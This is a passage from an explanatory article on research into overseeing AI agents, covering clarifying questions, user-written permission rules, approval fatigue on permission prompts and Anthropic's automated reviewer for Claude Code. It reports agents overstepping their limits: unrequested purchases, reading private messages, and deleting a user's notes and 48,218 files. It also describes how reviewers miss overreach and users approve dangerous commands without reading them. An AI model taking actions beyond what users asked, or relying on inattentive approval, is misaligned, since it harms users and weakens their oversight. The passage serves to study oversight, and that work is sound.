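With complete instructions, these models solved between 87 and 100 percent of the tool tasks, so asking questions made up for about half of what they lost when information was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked about unclear bug reports, which might surprise someone who had seen it ask questions when using software tools.

Ji and colleagues looked at which kinds of vagueness prompt agents to ask questions. Agents asked more often as the object of the instruction became less clear. Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30 percent of runs when the action was clearest, 63 percent at the third of the four levels, and 50 percent at the vaguest. The risk of damaging a shared system made little difference to how often agents asked. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily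 ask which of three old backups the user means, whereas a vague aim gives it nothing so specific to ask about. A request for a dangerous action may already contain all the information the agent needs.

How often questions appear also depends on the model and the software it runs in. Fewer than 2 percent of DeepSeek-v4 runs included a question. For Codex-5.1-mini, the figure was 32 percent in OpenAI's own Codex software and 11 percent in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex has a dedicated way to ask them.

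One sentence about the user can change how often an agent asks questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked only 124 and made less progress on the tasks. A developer could put such a sentence in a system prompt that the user never sees.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that agents given vague phrases like "the file" or "an appropriate color" often made confident wrong assumptions, whereas leaving the detail out sometimes made the gap easier to recognize. A user who adds a few loose words to be helpful may therefore make the agent less likely to ask a question.

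These gains depend on a user who always knows the answer and replies immediately. Real users may misunderstand the question or not have decided what they want. They may also be away, as William Baude was when Claude deleted his notes during his lunch.

### Rules that leave the decision for later

Writing a permission rule takes less foresight than predicting what an agent will do. Someone who forbids an agent to delete anything doesn't need to know which file it would have deleted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's requests, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

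One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The 35 people in the third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The table shows what happened to the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each person).

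| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The rules themselves blocked only 13 percent of the overreach. Counting the actions that people refused when asked, the group with rules blocked 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for the people who judged every action and 54 percent for those with the automated reviewer. Only the difference between 40 and 60 percent remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

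Users don't always object to overreach. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it. Yan has some evidence of what people did object to, because they had answered questions about similar actions beforehand. In 56 cases, a person had said that the assistant should never take that kind of action, but their rule was "ask", so they were prompted to approve or refuse it. They approved 24 of the 56. The rules therefore often failed to block in advance actions that people had just said they didn't want.

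Some people may have had good reasons to change their minds. "An optional add-on" sounds worse than $12 of travel insurance, and no real money was involved. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's requests required. Forbidding access to private information would not have blocked any required actions, because nothing in the simulated day required that information, but people couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules.

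It's less clear why the rules group approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about, when the group that judged every action approved only 40 percent. The people most opposed to an action may have forbidden it in their rules, so only the more willing people were asked about it. That can't be the whole explanation, because more overreach went ahead in the rules group even when the actions blocked automatically are counted.

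Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But once Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the saving of about 13 seconds wasn't statistically reliable. People in all three groups reported feeling equally in control.

Outside the study, a rule such as "never delete" also depends on the software recognizing which actions count as deleting. Yan built a prototype that used a language model to sort tools into categories. In tests, a "never" rule missed 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 percent of those it should have allowed, so even a firm rule can have an interpretation gap. The 113 participants did not face this problem because Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand.

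### What an approval rate can't show

Many agents ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent and suggests that many people click without really reading.

Permission prompts may help, but researchers can't tell from the approval rate alone. Suppose a person sees 1,000 prompts and should refuse 30 of them. A careful user refuses those 30 and approves the rest. Someone who refuses 30 at random will catch only about one of the bad commands, yet both users have an approval rate of 97 percent. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which prompts the user should have refused.

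In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. It also suggests that fatigue is only part of the explanation, since most testers did not refuse the command even when they had seen few prompts.

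The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with real files to lose. Claude Code users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But rejecting a plan doesn't show that they found a mistake, because they may have preferred another approach.

Anthropic's alternative is an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The company published these results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to judge than ambiguous ones. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance,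 a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

An automated reviewer that refers doubtful actions to the user still depends on the user's judgement. In Yan's study, the reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to people, who approved 46 percent of them.

### Recognizing a wrong interpretation

A preview helps only if the person can see what is wrong with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how carefully people think they have checked an agent's work, what they actually do to check it, and whether they find and fix a fault that researchers have planted. People may think they are checking more carefully without getting better at finding and fixing faults.

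*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people using a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

Better cockpit displays helped pilots notice mode changes, but they drew attention to one specific fact, whereas someone reading an agent's plan has to decide which of many facts matter. The reader may also stop looking once the plan seems workable, as people may have done when they approved invalid rules for robots. Experienced users also expect the most serious failures to be hard to notice.

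Recognition also depends on what the person already knows. The participant who asked about the Super Bowl could correct the software because hosting a game is obviously different from winning it. The developer who lost 48,218 files would have had a harder time spotting the mistake in a preview of the deletion script, because a list would probably have shown the linked files as part of the copy. The total might have revealed the mistake, but only to someone who knew roughly how many files the copy held.
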